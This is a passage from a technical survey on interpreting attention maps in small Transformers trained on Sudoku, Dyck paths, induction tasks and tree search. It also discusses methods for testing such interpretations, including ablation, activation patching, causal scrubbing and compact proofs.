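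The top left box contains cells 0–2, 9–11 and 18–20. When queries in these three runs attend to keys in the same three runs, the map shows nine 3-by-3 squares. The next box shifts this pattern by three places in both directions, and the third shifts it by six. Together, the three boxes produce 27 small squares within a 27-by-27 region. The map contains three such regions along its main diagonal and is empty elsewhere, because no box spans two bands of the board.

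A board of four by four cells with 2-by-2 boxes shows the same shapes in a smaller space. Its cells have the numbers 0 to 15:

```
same row            same column         same box

####............    #...#...#...#...    ##..##..........
####............    .#...#...#...#..    ##..##..........
####............    ..#...#...#...#.    ..##..##........
####............    ...#...#...#...#    ..##..##........
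....####........    #...#...#...#...    ##..##..........
....####........    .#...#...#...#..    ##..##..........
....####........    ..#...#...#...#.    ..##..##........
....####........    ...#...#...#...#    ..##..##........
........####....    #...#...#...#...    ........##..##..
........####....    .#...#...#...#..    ........##..##..
........####....    ..#...#...#...#.    ..........##..##
........####....    ...#...#...#...#    ..........##..##
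............####    #...#...#...#...    ........##..##..
............####    .#...#...#...#..    ........##..##..
............####    ..#...#...#...#.    ..........##..##
............####    ...#...#...#...#    ..........##..##
```

On the full board, each of the three maps has 729 bright entries, nine in every row, each with a weight of about 0.11 if the attention is even. All three follow one rule, "attend to cells in the same group", where the group is a row, column or box. Numbering the board's cells column by column would swap the row and column patterns, and numbering them box by box would turn the box pattern into solid blocks.

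A Sudoku map is a union of nine products S × S, one for each group S, so it shows some matching. Cells in row 3, for example, attend to row 3 and not row 4. The match is on the row number, which comes from the position embedding. An empty cell gives the same weight to every cell in its row, whichever digits they contain, so the map shows which cells the head attends to but not whether it has detected a conflict or a missing digit.

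Learned position embeddings can produce all three maps (same row, same column and same box) through the position–position table. With only rotary encoding, the first layer scores two blank cells by their distance. Distance alone determines whether two cells share a column, but not whether they share a row or a box. For example, cells 0 and 1 are one place apart in the same row, while cells 8 and 9 are one place apart in different rows. The layer therefore cannot produce the same-row or same-box map for blank cells.

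### Three trained Sudoku models

The Recurrent Transformer of 2023 uses learned position embeddings, one token per cell and full attention, so its maps should be directly comparable with the derivation. Yang and colleagues trained versions with one to four heads on Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits. The model had to learn the rules from puzzles and their solutions. The 81-by-81 heat maps show attention to rows, columns and boxes. Each of these relations has a separate head when the model has three or four heads, but with fewer, a single head can cover more than one relation.

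A single head that merges the three relations by attending evenly to a cell's 20 neighbours (the other cells in its row, column and box) could still collect the digits the cell can't take. But some deductions need to treat the relations separately. If only one empty cell in a row can hold a 5, the 5 must go there, even if other cells in its column or box could also hold a 5. This may be one reason why Yang and colleagues found that additional heads sped up training and that too few could reduce accuracy, though they did not test this explanation.

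Removing the position embeddings reduced accuracy from 100% to 0%. This was inevitable because, under full attention and without position information, all blank cells have the same input and can attend to the same keys, so they all get the same prediction. The experiment proves that the model needs position information, but not that it needs these particular maps.

In another experiment, the paper added a penalty during training for any cell that put less than half its attention on its own row, column and box. With 9,000 harder puzzles for training and 64 passes at test time, this raised the share of boards solved from 81.9% to 86.3%. The paper describes the maps as well learned even without the penalty, but the gain suggests that they could still be improved, at least on these harder puzzles.

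Because the model reuses one attention block, its maps don't necessarily show a first layer. On the first pass, the block receives token and position embeddings, and the four score tables from the previous section apply. On the second pass, the same weights receive the output of the first, so the score between two cells can depend on everything those cells attended to earlier. The description of the heat maps does not specify which pass they come from. The residual stream carries the position embeddings forward, so a map based on position could well stay the same through all the passes, but confirming that would require comparing them.

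Kniazev and Fijalkow also found heads that concentrate on parts of the board, but in the middle layers. Some attend to a row, column or box, and others to a group of three rows or three columns. The clues can come in any order, so the regularity shows only when they draw the attention in the shape of the board. They draw the attention from the marker after the last clue, so S contains only the marker's position, and T contains the clues from one region.

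They tested three of these heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many puzzles and so removes information specific to the current puzzle. They then measured the logits of illegal placements, where the digit is already in the relevant part of the region. For comparison, they took the same measurement in a region of the same kind in which the head does not specialise.

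| Region the head reads | Layer (of 8) | Change in the head's own region | Change in the comparison region |
|---|---|---|---|
| columns 4–6 | 4 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| rows 7–9 | 5 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| box 5 | 6 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

A logit rise of 0.94 to 1.69 makes an illegal placement about 2.5 to 5.5 times as likely relative to a placement whose logit stays the same. The effect is confined to the region the map highlights, which is good evidence that the map reflects what these heads do. But the result covers three heads, and Kniazev and Fijalkow leave open how the query and key weights select the region. The result also does not carry over to the first layer. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a model's internal vectors, recovered exactly which digits each row, column and box contained from the middle layers. Probes trained on the first three layers did not work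 on later ones, so the representation these heads use seems to form at about the fourth layer.

Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, measured attention to the 20 neighbours directly instead of judging heat maps by eye. Their model repeatedly applies the same four-layer Transformer to two sets of internal vectors. It receives the puzzle again in one type of step, the L-update, but not in the other, the H-update. If a cell's attention were spread evenly over the board, its neighbours would receive 20/81 of it, or about 25%.

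Attention was more local in L-updates than in H-updates in every layer, but only slightly in the first. For blank cells with no rule violation among their neighbours, the share of attention on neighbours was 5 percentage points higher in L-updates in the first layer and 24 points higher in the last. Shen and colleagues describe the last-layer difference as roughly 47%, which, as a relative difference, implies shares of about 76% and 52%. For cells with a violation nearby, the first-layer difference was less than 2 points. One example map in the paper, from a first-layer head and a cell of this kind, shows 81% against 24%, a much larger difference than is typical. The measure adds up attention to rows, columns and boxes, so we cannot tell from it whether different heads handle them, as in the Recurrent Transformer.

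This model also runs its first layer repeatedly, and only the first pass comes before any other processing. The model uses rotary encoding, and both sets of internal vectors start the same at every position, so on that pass the layer must score blank cells by distance. Shen and colleagues began measuring at the second cycle, after earlier passes had moved information around the board.

They also tested five separately trained models on 1,000 puzzles while blocking attention to certain cells in all L-updates, keeping the weights fixed.

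| Cells available in L-updates | Cells correct | Boards solved |
|---|---|---|
| all (no change) | 83.6% | 55.2% |
| all except the 20 neighbours | 53.7% | 0.0% |
| only the 20 neighbours | 64.2% | 12.8% |
| only 20 random cells | 51.1% | 0.0% |

(In each case, a cell could still attend to itself and to a few extra tokens at the start of the sequence.)

Without access to the neighbours, the models solved almost no boards, but access to the neighbours alone was far from enough. The average results with 20 neighbours and with 20 random cells suggest that it matters which cells remain, but the difference in correct cells was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), and the five models varied widely when they could see only the neighbours. The models depend on access to the neighbours somewhere in the L-updates, but because the masks covered every head in all four layers at once, the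 experiment does not show how much of that dependence is in the first layer.

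## How can a reading of an attention map be tested?

Suppose a first-layer head shows a clear diagonal on edge lists such as `7 →2 , 7 →9 , 3 →7 , 3 →5`, so that the end of each edge attends to the token just before it. A natural reading has three parts: the head finds the start of the edge, it copies the start's identity to the end, and the model needs this copy to find its path. The map bears only on the first part, and even there it doesn't show whether the head selects the start of the edge or just the previous token, because in this format they are always the same token.

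Tests of a reading of an attention map range from adding up attention weights to proving a theorem about the model. Stronger tests usually take more work, and a false reading can pass almost any one of them.

### Scoring the pattern and editing the input

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a position paper from 2020, argued that researchers too often assume, without checking, that a single example represents the phenomenon it illustrates. The cheapest remedy is to look at many inputs. One can average their maps, or write the reading as a template T, with Tᵢⱼ = 1 where query i should attend to key j and 0 elsewhere, and score each map against it:

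score = (1/|Q|) Σ Tᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all keys and over the set Q of queries that the rule covers. A score of 1 means that all attention from these queries goes to the keys specified by the rule. The baseline is the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly, which is 0.23 for the list above under a causal mask.

A high average score on thousands of new inputs rules out a lucky example, but it doesn't show why the head attends there. The average can also hide differences between inputs. A mean of 0.50 could come from a head that always puts half its weight on the correct cell, or from one that puts all its weight there in half the lists and none in the others. The spread of the scores distinguishes these two cases.

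Editing the input helps separate position from content. If we reorder the edges, a diagonal one place back stays in place, while cells that link two mentions of node 7 move with the node. We can also change a single token. If `→7` at position 8 attends to the `7` at position 4 because the nodes match, it should stop doing so when we change that `7` to an `8`. Comparing scores is safer than comparing weights here, since removing one strong match raises every other weight in the row.

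Reordering whole edges cannot distinguish some explanations, because each end still follows its own start and each comma still sits at a multiple of three. To separate "one place back" from "the start of the same edge", we would have to break the format, for instance by putting a filler token between the start and end of an edge. If the model was never trained on such lists, its attention may change simply because the format is unfamiliar, so a changed map is hard to interpret.

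### Checking the weights and the residual stream

The score tables of the first layer show whether a rule holds for all inputs, not just the sampled ones. If a head attends to the previous token because of its position, the position–position table should have its highest entries just below the main diagonal, and the tables that involve tokens should contribute little to the scores.

Gross and colleagues made a check of this kind quantitatively in their models that output the largest of four numbers. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of simple components, each the product of one list of query values and one list of key values. In the token table, the largest component had a singular value of about 7,800 and the next about 13, so the largest component makes up nearly the whole table. It corresponds to the rule already described, "attend to larger numbers,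 whatever the query".

A similar check on the output table shows whether a head copies. Elhage and colleagues divided the sum of the table's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The result is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, which suggests that attending to a token generally raises that token's own logit, and −1 if all are negative, which suggests suppression. Because this number summarizes the whole table, it can hide exceptions for particular tokens.

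Weight checks have other limits. A striking entry may belong to two tokens that never occur together, and in a deeper model the tables don't show whether later layers use the head's output.

Linear probes test whether information has arrived at a position. A researcher trains one probe on the residual stream before the layer and another after it, both to predict the same fact. If only the second succeeds, the layer has made the fact available there. In the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues, the probe score for reading the complete edge at its end rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it.

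Comparing probe accuracy before and after the layer matters because a fact may already be partly predictable from the token and its position. Even a clear rise in accuracy doesn't show that the head caused it if the layer also contains an MLP, although a probe placed between the head and the MLP can help. The main weakness of probes is that they find information a classifier can extract, which the model itself may never use.

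### Removing and replacing components

Ablation tests whether the model uses a head. Kniazev and Fijalkow used mean ablation on their Sudoku heads. Another option is zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero. If accuracy collapses, the model depended on the head's usual output. However, ablation removes that output entirely, so the damage would be the same whether the head was finding edge starts or just attending one place back. The result therefore does little to show which reading of the map is right.

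The values used to replace a component's output in an ablation can also mislead. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) argues that the claim "this component doesn't matter" means that the component carries no information relevant to the task. Such a component may still supply a constant that later layers rely on. Zero ablation removes that constant. Mean ablation keeps it but can produce a value that never occurs. For example, if a head writes +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the others, its mean is 0.

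Ablation can also make an important component look useless. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical model that normally uses modules M1 and M2, but has learned to use M3 as a backup when M2's output is zero. Setting M2's output to zero therefore activates M3, and performance hardly changes. Redwood Research prefers resampling, which replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. M2's output then looks normal but is wrong for the current input, so M3 stays inactive and performance drops.

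Activation patching chooses that other input deliberately. Suppose that a model has to name the node above node 7, and that two lists differ only in one edge, which is `3 →7` in the clean list and `5 →7` in the corrupted one. We save the first-layer head's output at `→7` on the clean list, insert it while the model processes the corrupted list, and measure LD, the logit of 3 minus the logit of 5. The usual score is

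(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If LD is 6 on the clean list, −6 on the corrupted list and 3 after patching, the score is (3 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 0.75. Replacing one vector restored three quarters of the difference, which is good evidence that the head's output at this position carries the start's identity to the answer.

We can also patch the attention weights and the values separately. If the head attends one place back regardless of the tokens, its map is the same for both lists, so patching only the map should change nothing and patching only the values should have the full effect. For a head that matches nodes, it would be more informative to use two lists where the matching node is in different places, because patching the map should then have an effect.

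Patching tests a component only on the chosen input pairs, and it can miss a component that has a backup. A high score doesn't establish that a component is special without a random baseline, as Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* points out. All tests that swap activations are also limited by the choice of hypotheses. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that its researchers had to decide which hypotheses to test and might miss the actual structure by testing the wrong ones.

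We can test a reading more directly by overwriting the map. We replace the head's attention weights with the template, for example 1.00 on the cell one place back and 0 elsewhere, leave the values unchanged, and measure the loss. If the loss stays the same, the attention outside the template was unnecessary, and so were any differences in strength within it.

A reading can be tested by replacing the learned map with one built from the reading and checking whether the model still performs well. The test needs a control, such as a map with even weights or a diagonal in the wrong place. If the control works just as well, the model doesn't depend on where this head attends. A sensible reading can also fail the test, because later layers were trained alongside the learned map and may rely on small weights that the reading leaves out.

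### From attention map to algorithm: the Dyck-path study

A Dyck path is a sequence with equally many up-steps and down-steps that never falls below its starting level, like a string of balanced brackets. The zeta map is a one-to-one rule that turns each Dyck path into another of the same length. Mathematicians already had several procedures for computing it. Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026), in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small Transformer on the zeta map and searched the trained model for another procedure.

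The model has an encoder, which processes the whole input path, and a decoder, which writes the output one step at a time. Each has one layer with one attention head, and the decoder also has cross-attention, which reads from the encoder's output. The model has about 340,000 parameters and reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy on paths of 26 steps, of which there are 742,900. The cross-attention map was the most informative. Its queries are output steps and its keys are input positions. The encoder has already mixed information between positions, so the keys are not raw embeddings.

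Huang and colleagues found three recurring patterns. At the start of the output, the decoder attended to positions at the highest levels of the path, where the level is the number of up-steps so far minus the number of down-steps. It then often moved along a run of down-steps, one place at a time. It put no attention on up-steps. To test the last pattern, they masked the up-steps in the cross-attention, and accuracy fell negligibly.

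Masking positions that receive almost no attention in the map mainly tests whether those small weights have a large effect. Let m be the share of attention on the masked positions, u the attention-weighted average of the vectors the head reads there, and r the same average over the other positions. Masking changes the head's output from (1 − m)r + mu to r, a difference of m(r − u). If m is close to zero, this difference is tiny unless the vectors at the masked positions are very large. The experiment rules out that exception, but otherwise it only confirms what the map had already made very likely.

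Masking the up-steps in cross-attention can't show that they are irrelevant, because the encoder may already have stored information about them at the down-step positions. Huang and colleagues consider this possibility and say their tests show that it has not, but masking would be just as harmless if it had. The down-steps are also sufficient in principle, because their positions determine the whole path. Blocking the encoder's own attention from down-steps to up-steps would better test whether it stores this information. To test the reading of the cross-attention map, one could mask the positions it highlights and compare the damage with that from masking equally many other down-steps.

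Linear probes recovered the level of a position from the encoder's output with 84% accuracy. This supports the idea that the encoder computes levels, but some of that accuracy could come from position alone, because odd positions always have odd levels and levels near either end of the path have to be low. Huang and colleagues report no probe on the raw embeddings for comparison.

They then turned these observations into an explicit procedure, which they call the scaffolding map. It starts from the peaks, where an up-step is followed by a down-step, and works from the highest level to the lowest. In each round it outputs, from right to left, the steps at the peaks of the current level and at the positions of its "agents". Each peak then sends out two agents, one moving right along consecutive down-steps and the other moving left along consecutive up-steps. An agent disappears when its run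 of steps ends.

In the path `U U D U D D`, the peaks are at positions 2 and 4, both at level 2, so the first round outputs the steps at positions 4 and 2, which are U U. The peaks send agents to positions 5, 3 and 1. The peak at position 4 sends no agent left because position 3 holds a down-step. The second round outputs D D U. Only the agent at position 5 can continue, and it moves to position 6, where the last round outputs D. The result is `U U D D U D`.

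Huang and colleagues proved that the scaffolding map equals the zeta map for paths of every length, up to a convention about the direction of reading. This doesn't prove that the model uses the procedure, because the theorem would be true whatever the model did. Some evidence suggests that the model doesn't follow the procedure literally. The procedure visits every position once, so half of its visits are to up-steps, where the decoder puts no attention.

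According to the paper, attention patterns alone do not prove a mechanism, the model seems to implement a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm, and even small models may reach different internal solutions from different random starts. (In theory, a model that handles balanced brackets correctly can have almost arbitrary attention patterns.) The map was useful here because it suggested a procedure that people could then check without the model.

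### Causal scrubbing

Activation patching usually tests one replacement at a time, while causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation by making, in a single run, all the replacements that the explanation permits.

The researcher first writes the explanation as a graph that assigns features of the input to parts of the model. The algorithm then works backwards from the output, replacing each component's activation with one from another input. If the explanation assigns a feature to the component, the other input must have the same value for that feature. If the explanation treats the component as unimportant, the algorithm can use any input. Different branches of the computation get different inputs, so a single run can combine many inputs. When Redwood Research tested its most detailed explanation of a model that checks whether parentheses are balanced, a run combined up to 51 inputs.

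In the edge-list example, the explanation might be that the only important information in the head's output at the end of an edge is which node the edge starts from. We could test this by replacing the head's output at `→7` in `3 →7` with its output at `→9` in `3 →9` from another list. If the head also wrote the edge's position in the list, and later layers used it, the replacement would make the model's predictions worse.

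Brinkmann and colleagues measure how much performance survives with

recovered performance = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed the loss after the replacements, and L_random the loss of a model that gives every answer the same logit. Suppose the three losses are 0.10, 0.37 and 2.77 (the last is the loss from guessing evenly among 16 nodes). Then

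(0.37 − 2.77) / (0.10 − 2.77) = −2.40 / −2.67 = 0.90

A value of 1 means that the replacements did no harm on average, and 0 means that the scrubbed model is no better than random. At a value of 0.90, the probability the model typically assigned to the correct answer fell from about 0.90 to 0.69. The value does not mean that the explanation covers 90% of what the model does.

The score also depends on the baseline. Redwood Research uses the model's loss after shuffling the correct labels among the inputs. This is higher than the loss from guessing uniformly, because confident wrong answers produce a large loss. If shuffling gave a loss of 4.75 in our example, the same scrubbed model would score 0.94.

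The choice of baseline can change an explanation's score greatly, so a percentage tells us very little unless we know what counts as zero. The most detailed explanation of the parenthesis model recovered 72%, on a scale where the loss for shuffled labels (4.30) counts as 0% and the loss of the intact model (0.0003) counts as 100%. The loss after scrubbing was 1.22. Guessing "balanced" and "unbalanced" with equal probability gives a loss of 0.69, and with that as the baseline the score would be about −76%. The explanation had still captured something, because the scrubbed model classified 82% of the sequences correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would have been right for 74%.

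Causal scrubbing has also exposed gaps in the standard account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In this account, a first-layer head supplies information about the previous token, and the induction head uses it to find the right place. When Redwood Research tested this account in a two-layer language model without MLPs, the simple version recovered only 35% of performance. A refined version, in which the induction head could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and its queries and values had access to more of the first layer's output, recovered 86%.

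The refined version also used an idealised map for three first-layer heads that attend to repeated occurrences of the current token. Redwood Research treated the important part of these heads' output as what the heads would write if every token attended only to itself. This makes sense in the first layer because two copies of a token have the same embedding there and so contribute the same token information. The 86% is for the whole explanation, so it doesn't show how well the idealised maps would do alone.

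False explanations can pass. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tested the method on small artificial computations whose workings were known. One added up four digits in a fixed order, and the test compared 24 hypotheses about that order. The loss was zero for the correct order and tended to be higher the more of the order a hypothesis got wrong, which is how the method should behave. Other cases went less well:

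- Gains and losses can cancel out. If the intact model has losses of 0.1 and 0.7 on two inputs and the scrubbed model has 0.7 and 0.1, the average is the same although the behaviour has changed. This is mainly a danger when the model makes many mistakes to begin with.
- A hypothesis can be right about the result and wrong about the steps. A computation that compared 1/x with 1/y passed as one that compared y with x. Breaking the explanation into smaller steps reduces this problem.
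- Two features that always go together in the data permit the same replacements. With ordinary edge lists, scrubbing therefore can't separate "one place back" from "the start of the same edge" any better than the average map could.

A test would catch many cases of cancellation if it searched for the most damaging replacements that an explanation permits instead of averaging over random ones. This would not help with the edge lists, because no permitted replacement distinguishes the two rules.

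One of scrubbing's developers later wrote that the method's main contribution had been negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon such work within months. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Another researcher replied that scrubbing had worked reasonably well on toy models, and that explanations of modular arithmetic had held up in his own tests. The reply seems more relevant to first-layer maps in small symbolic models.

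### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

If two rules agree on all the training data, we need inputs on which they disagree to tell them apart. An informal experiment with repeated letters used such inputs to test two small models without MLPs. Each 24-letter training sequence was a random six-letter block written four times. One model had two layers, and the other had a single layer with "smeared keys", which mix each key with the one before it so that one layer can do what an induction head normally needs two for. Their losses on ordinary test sequences were fairly close, at 1.24 for the one-layer model and 1.40 for the two-layer model.

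The attention maps and weights of the one-layer and two-layer models suggested different procedures. Two heads in the one-layer model copied the letter five places back, which is the next letter whenever a six-letter block repeats. The two-layer model seemed to avoid copying the most recent four to six letters and to go back to the first place where the next letter had appeared. Both procedures give the same answer when the block has six letters.

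The test was to give the models 12 different letters, such as `XYZRSTABCDEF`. If the readings were right, the one-layer model should prefer to continue with `ABCDEF`, and the two-layer model should go back to `XYZRST`. These are the average losses on the next 12 letters for each continuation:

| Continuation | One-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| `ABCDEFABCDEF` | 0.73 | 6.42 |
| `XYZRSTXYZRST` | 0.99 | 0.73 |

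Each model did better on the continuation predicted for it, and the two-layer model did far better. The one-layer model did almost as well on the other continuation, so the evidence for its "five places back" rule is weaker, and other rules that favour recent letters might have led to the same prediction. The experimenter was also unsure which exact algorithm the two-layer model used. A successful prediction supports every reading that would have implied it, including those nobody has written down.

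The weights led to another prediction, this time about valid training sequences. In both models, the direct path from the embedding to the output made the same letter less likely to appear twice in a row. This usually helps, because a random next letter matches the current one only once in 26 times, but it should raise the loss on blocks such as `AABBCC`. On these sequences the loss rose to 2.31 in both models. The average test loss did not reveal this weakness because such blocks are rare.

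A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the reading may be wrong or the strange input may have triggered another part of the model that plays no role on ordinary inputs.

### What a proof adds

All the tests so far use samples of inputs, except direct checks of the weights, which usually don't cover the whole model. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues instead use an explanation of the model to guarantee a minimum accuracy over every possible input. They take much less computation than trying every input, as they should if the explanation is good.

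Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a worst-case ablation. An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts of a model with zero, an average or a random sample. A proof has to hold even if these parts take the values that hurt performance most. If the model would still be right on an input with those values, that input counts towards the guarantee.

Much of the saving in their models comes from attention taking weighted averages, so it is enough to check simple sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the model is right on every simple sequence that can be built from the numbers in a longer mix, it is also right on the mix. Checking only these cases gave the 95.3% guarantee mentioned earlier.

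Shorter proofs have to use more of the explanation, such as the rule for attention to larger numbers, so they are more sensitive to how accurate that rule is. In one family of proofs, equally long proofs gave higher guarantees for models whose token table was closer to a single component. The guarantee can therefore be used to measure how faithful an explanation is.

But an explanation can be right even if its guarantee is low. Replacing the whole token table with its main component causes only a small error. If the proof instead approximates each of the matrices that make up the table and assumes that their errors combine in the worst way, it overestimates the error by orders of magnitude, and the guarantee is useless. The real errors mostly don't combine that way, but nobody has a short argument for why. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger models will have the same problem.

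Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare explanations of how a network works. Their networks have one hidden layer and no attention, and learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, for example two ways of rearranging five objects. Earlier researchers had explained this kind of network in two different ways. Wu and colleagues found structure that both explanations had missed, and turned those two explanations and their own into programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. A false explanation can lower this guarantee but never raise it above the true accuracy.

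A proof based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and was three times faster than trying every input. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Causal tests may support several accounts that each capture part of a mechanism, whereas here the missing parts lowered the guarantee. For the other 55% of the networks, the explanation may be incomplete or the proof too pessimistic, and we can't tell which from the guarantee alone.

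*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity, however researchers found it. The method is still at an early stage for attention maps. The one-layer models of Gross and colleagues had no MLP or layer normalisation, while most models whose maps researchers want to explain have at least one of the two.

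## How does the first layer join the parts of one item?

The edge `3 →7` takes up two positions, and at the input each position holds only its own node. If the first layer left them that way, a later head looking for the node above 7 could easily match `→7`, but it could copy only what that position holds, and the 3 is one position earlier. Studies of small Transformers have repeatedly found that the first layer gathers the parts of an item at one position, usually at its last part or at the separator after it. Later layers can then search by one part and retrieve the other.

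### Previous-token heads and induction heads

The best-known example is the induction head in language models, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. If `4 9` appeared earlier, a new `4` makes `9` more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies these heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens and then repeating it. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of which words usually go together doesn't help. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one and raise that token's probability.

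Take the sequence `8 4 9 2 4`. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one place back from every position and copies what it finds:

| Position | Own token | Copied from the position before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

At position 5, the induction head's query contains the current token, 4. Its keys contain the copied tokens, so the best match is position 3, where the copied token is also 4. Its values contain each position's own token, so the head copies the 9 from position 3.

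Leaving out position embeddings, position j holds eⱼ + W_OV eⱼ₋₁ after the first layer, where W_OV belongs to the previous-token head. If W is the combined query and key matrix of the induction head, its score is proportional to

eᵢᵀ W (eⱼ + W_OV eⱼ₋₁) = eᵢᵀ W eⱼ + eᵢᵀ W W_OV eⱼ₋₁

The last term compares the current token with the token before position j. In an induction head, it is large when the two tokens match. Unlike most terms in a second-layer score, it reduces to a fixed table of values for token pairs, because a previous-token head attends to the preceding position whatever the tokens are.

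An ordinary one-layer model has no such term. Its score for position j depends on what is at i and j, and the token at j − 1 doesn't enter into it. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation with the smeared keys described earlier,

kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

where σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. The researchers then measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Standard models with two or more layers gain about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), while one-layer models never gain much. With smeared keys, the improvement appeared in one-layer models too, and it came earlier in training in two-layer models.

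In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this gain. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence of how much the heads contribute.

A model can have an induction head in a later layer without a diagonal attention pattern in an earlier one. GPT-2 shows signs of a second mechanism, in which the earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their position embedding. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The earlier head's attention map therefore links identical tokens, and no position has to store information about two neighbouring tokens.

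### What a single layer can't look up

Looking up an edge is hard for one layer for the same reason as induction, and Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove a theorem about this in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. The model sees a list of M edges followed by a query node that is the start of exactly one of them, and has to output the end of that edge. In a one-layer model, the attention score that the last position gives to an end token can depend on that token, its position and the query node, but not on the start of the edge. The head therefore can't pick out the right end, and the layer has to send the last position a summary detailed enough to cover any edge.

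Ma and Sojoudi quantify this by counting the bits that one layer of attention can deliver to a position, which is roughly the number of heads times the width times the numerical precision. They prove that in a one-layer model this product must grow at least in proportion to M, which is of order N² in a dense graph with N nodes. They also construct a two-layer model that carries out a complete depth-first search (follow edges until stuck, then go back and try another branch), for which a product of order N log N is enough. Its first layer only copies information from the preceding token, so that the token for each edge's end node also holds the edge's start node.

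The theorem bounds the width that attention needs, not its running time or number of parameters, and it rules out little for small graphs. The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues has one head per layer and a width of 128. At 32 bits of precision, that is 4,096 bits, whereas 60 bits would be enough to record the ends of its 15 edges, chosen from 16 nodes. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a one-layer lookup in this model, so it can't be why the model joins its edges. Ease of learning may be a better explanation, since copying from a neighbouring position and matching a token are both simple operations.

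### Joining the edges of a tree

The tree model has six layers and 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues used linear probes to see which positions held the complete edge and which held the goal. They trained the probes on 8,000 examples and tested them on another 8,000. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 when a probe makes no errors.

| Probe reads from | Probe predicts | Before the first layer | After the first layer |
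|---|---|---|---|
| start of an edge | the whole edge | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| end of an edge | the whole edge | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| a position in the path | the goal | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The first row is a control. The start of an edge comes before its end, so the causal mask prevents the start from attending to the end, and the probe's score there hardly rises. If the layout of the list revealed the edges, the score should have risen at the start as well.

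The last row shows that the single first-layer head has a second function. Its position–position table (one of the four tables that make up a first-layer score) has its highest values where the end of an edge attends to the start just before it. For positions after the goal, the highest values are at the goal's position. The map therefore shows a diagonal with gaps in the edge list, followed by a vertical stripe at the goal.

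The head also has a third function, which depends on the position–token table. At certain positions that hold nothing the model still needs, such as commas, the head attends to the start token of a particular node. Position 36, for example, usually attends to node 6. It can't if node 6 hasn't appeared yet or is a leaf, since leaves never occur as starts. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens because the model uses them as working memory.

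The later layers use the joined edges to climb from the goal towards the root. In the list `7 →2 , 7 →9 , 3 →7 , 3 →5`, with goal 9 and root 3, the steps are:

1. The first layer puts 7 at the position of `→9` and 3 at the position of `→7`. It also copies the goal, 9, to the last position.
2. The second-layer head matches 9 with `→9` and copies the 7 it finds there to the last position.
3. The third-layer head matches 7 with `→7` and copies the 3.

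The last position now holds the whole chain from 9 back to 3, so the next node on the path is 7. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do this "deduction heads".

A deduction head resembles an induction head that runs backwards. An induction head needs the copied token in its keys to find the right place, whereas a deduction head finds it by the end token, which was there from the start, and needs the copied token in its values. The paper calls this K-composition, the usual name for keys that read an earlier head's output, but its formula seems to put the first head's output on the query side, where the copied goal is, and plain embeddings on the key side. Because the copied token is in the values, patching only the keys of a deduction head could miss its dependence on the joined edges.

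The researchers tested the climb with causal scrubbing. They hypothesized that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal into the last position. They replaced each head's output with its output on another tree that has the same node at that height. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges, which is as far as five heads can climb. On longer paths, the hypothesis still described most of what the heads in the first four layers did, but it failed for the heads in the last two layers.

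For the first layer, this hypothesis covers only the copied goal. The evidence that the head joins the start and end of each edge comes from the probes, the weights, and the later heads, which retrieve an edge's start from the position of its end. The evidence from the later heads matters most, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

On longer paths, the model also climbs the tree from the nodes in its register tokens and merges the partial paths. When that isn't enough, the last two heads apply a heuristic. They attend to the end of every edge except those that start at the current node, lower the logit of the edge's end and raise the logit of its start. This doesn't lower the logits of the current node's children, and it raises the logits of those that have children themselves, so the model favours a child that isn't a dead end. The heads can exclude edges by their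 start only because the first layer has copied the identity of each edge's start to the position of its end.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled lists but analyzed only lists that run from the leaves up to the root. They report only preliminary signs that the model works similarly on lists in other orders.

### Different algorithms on the same joined edges

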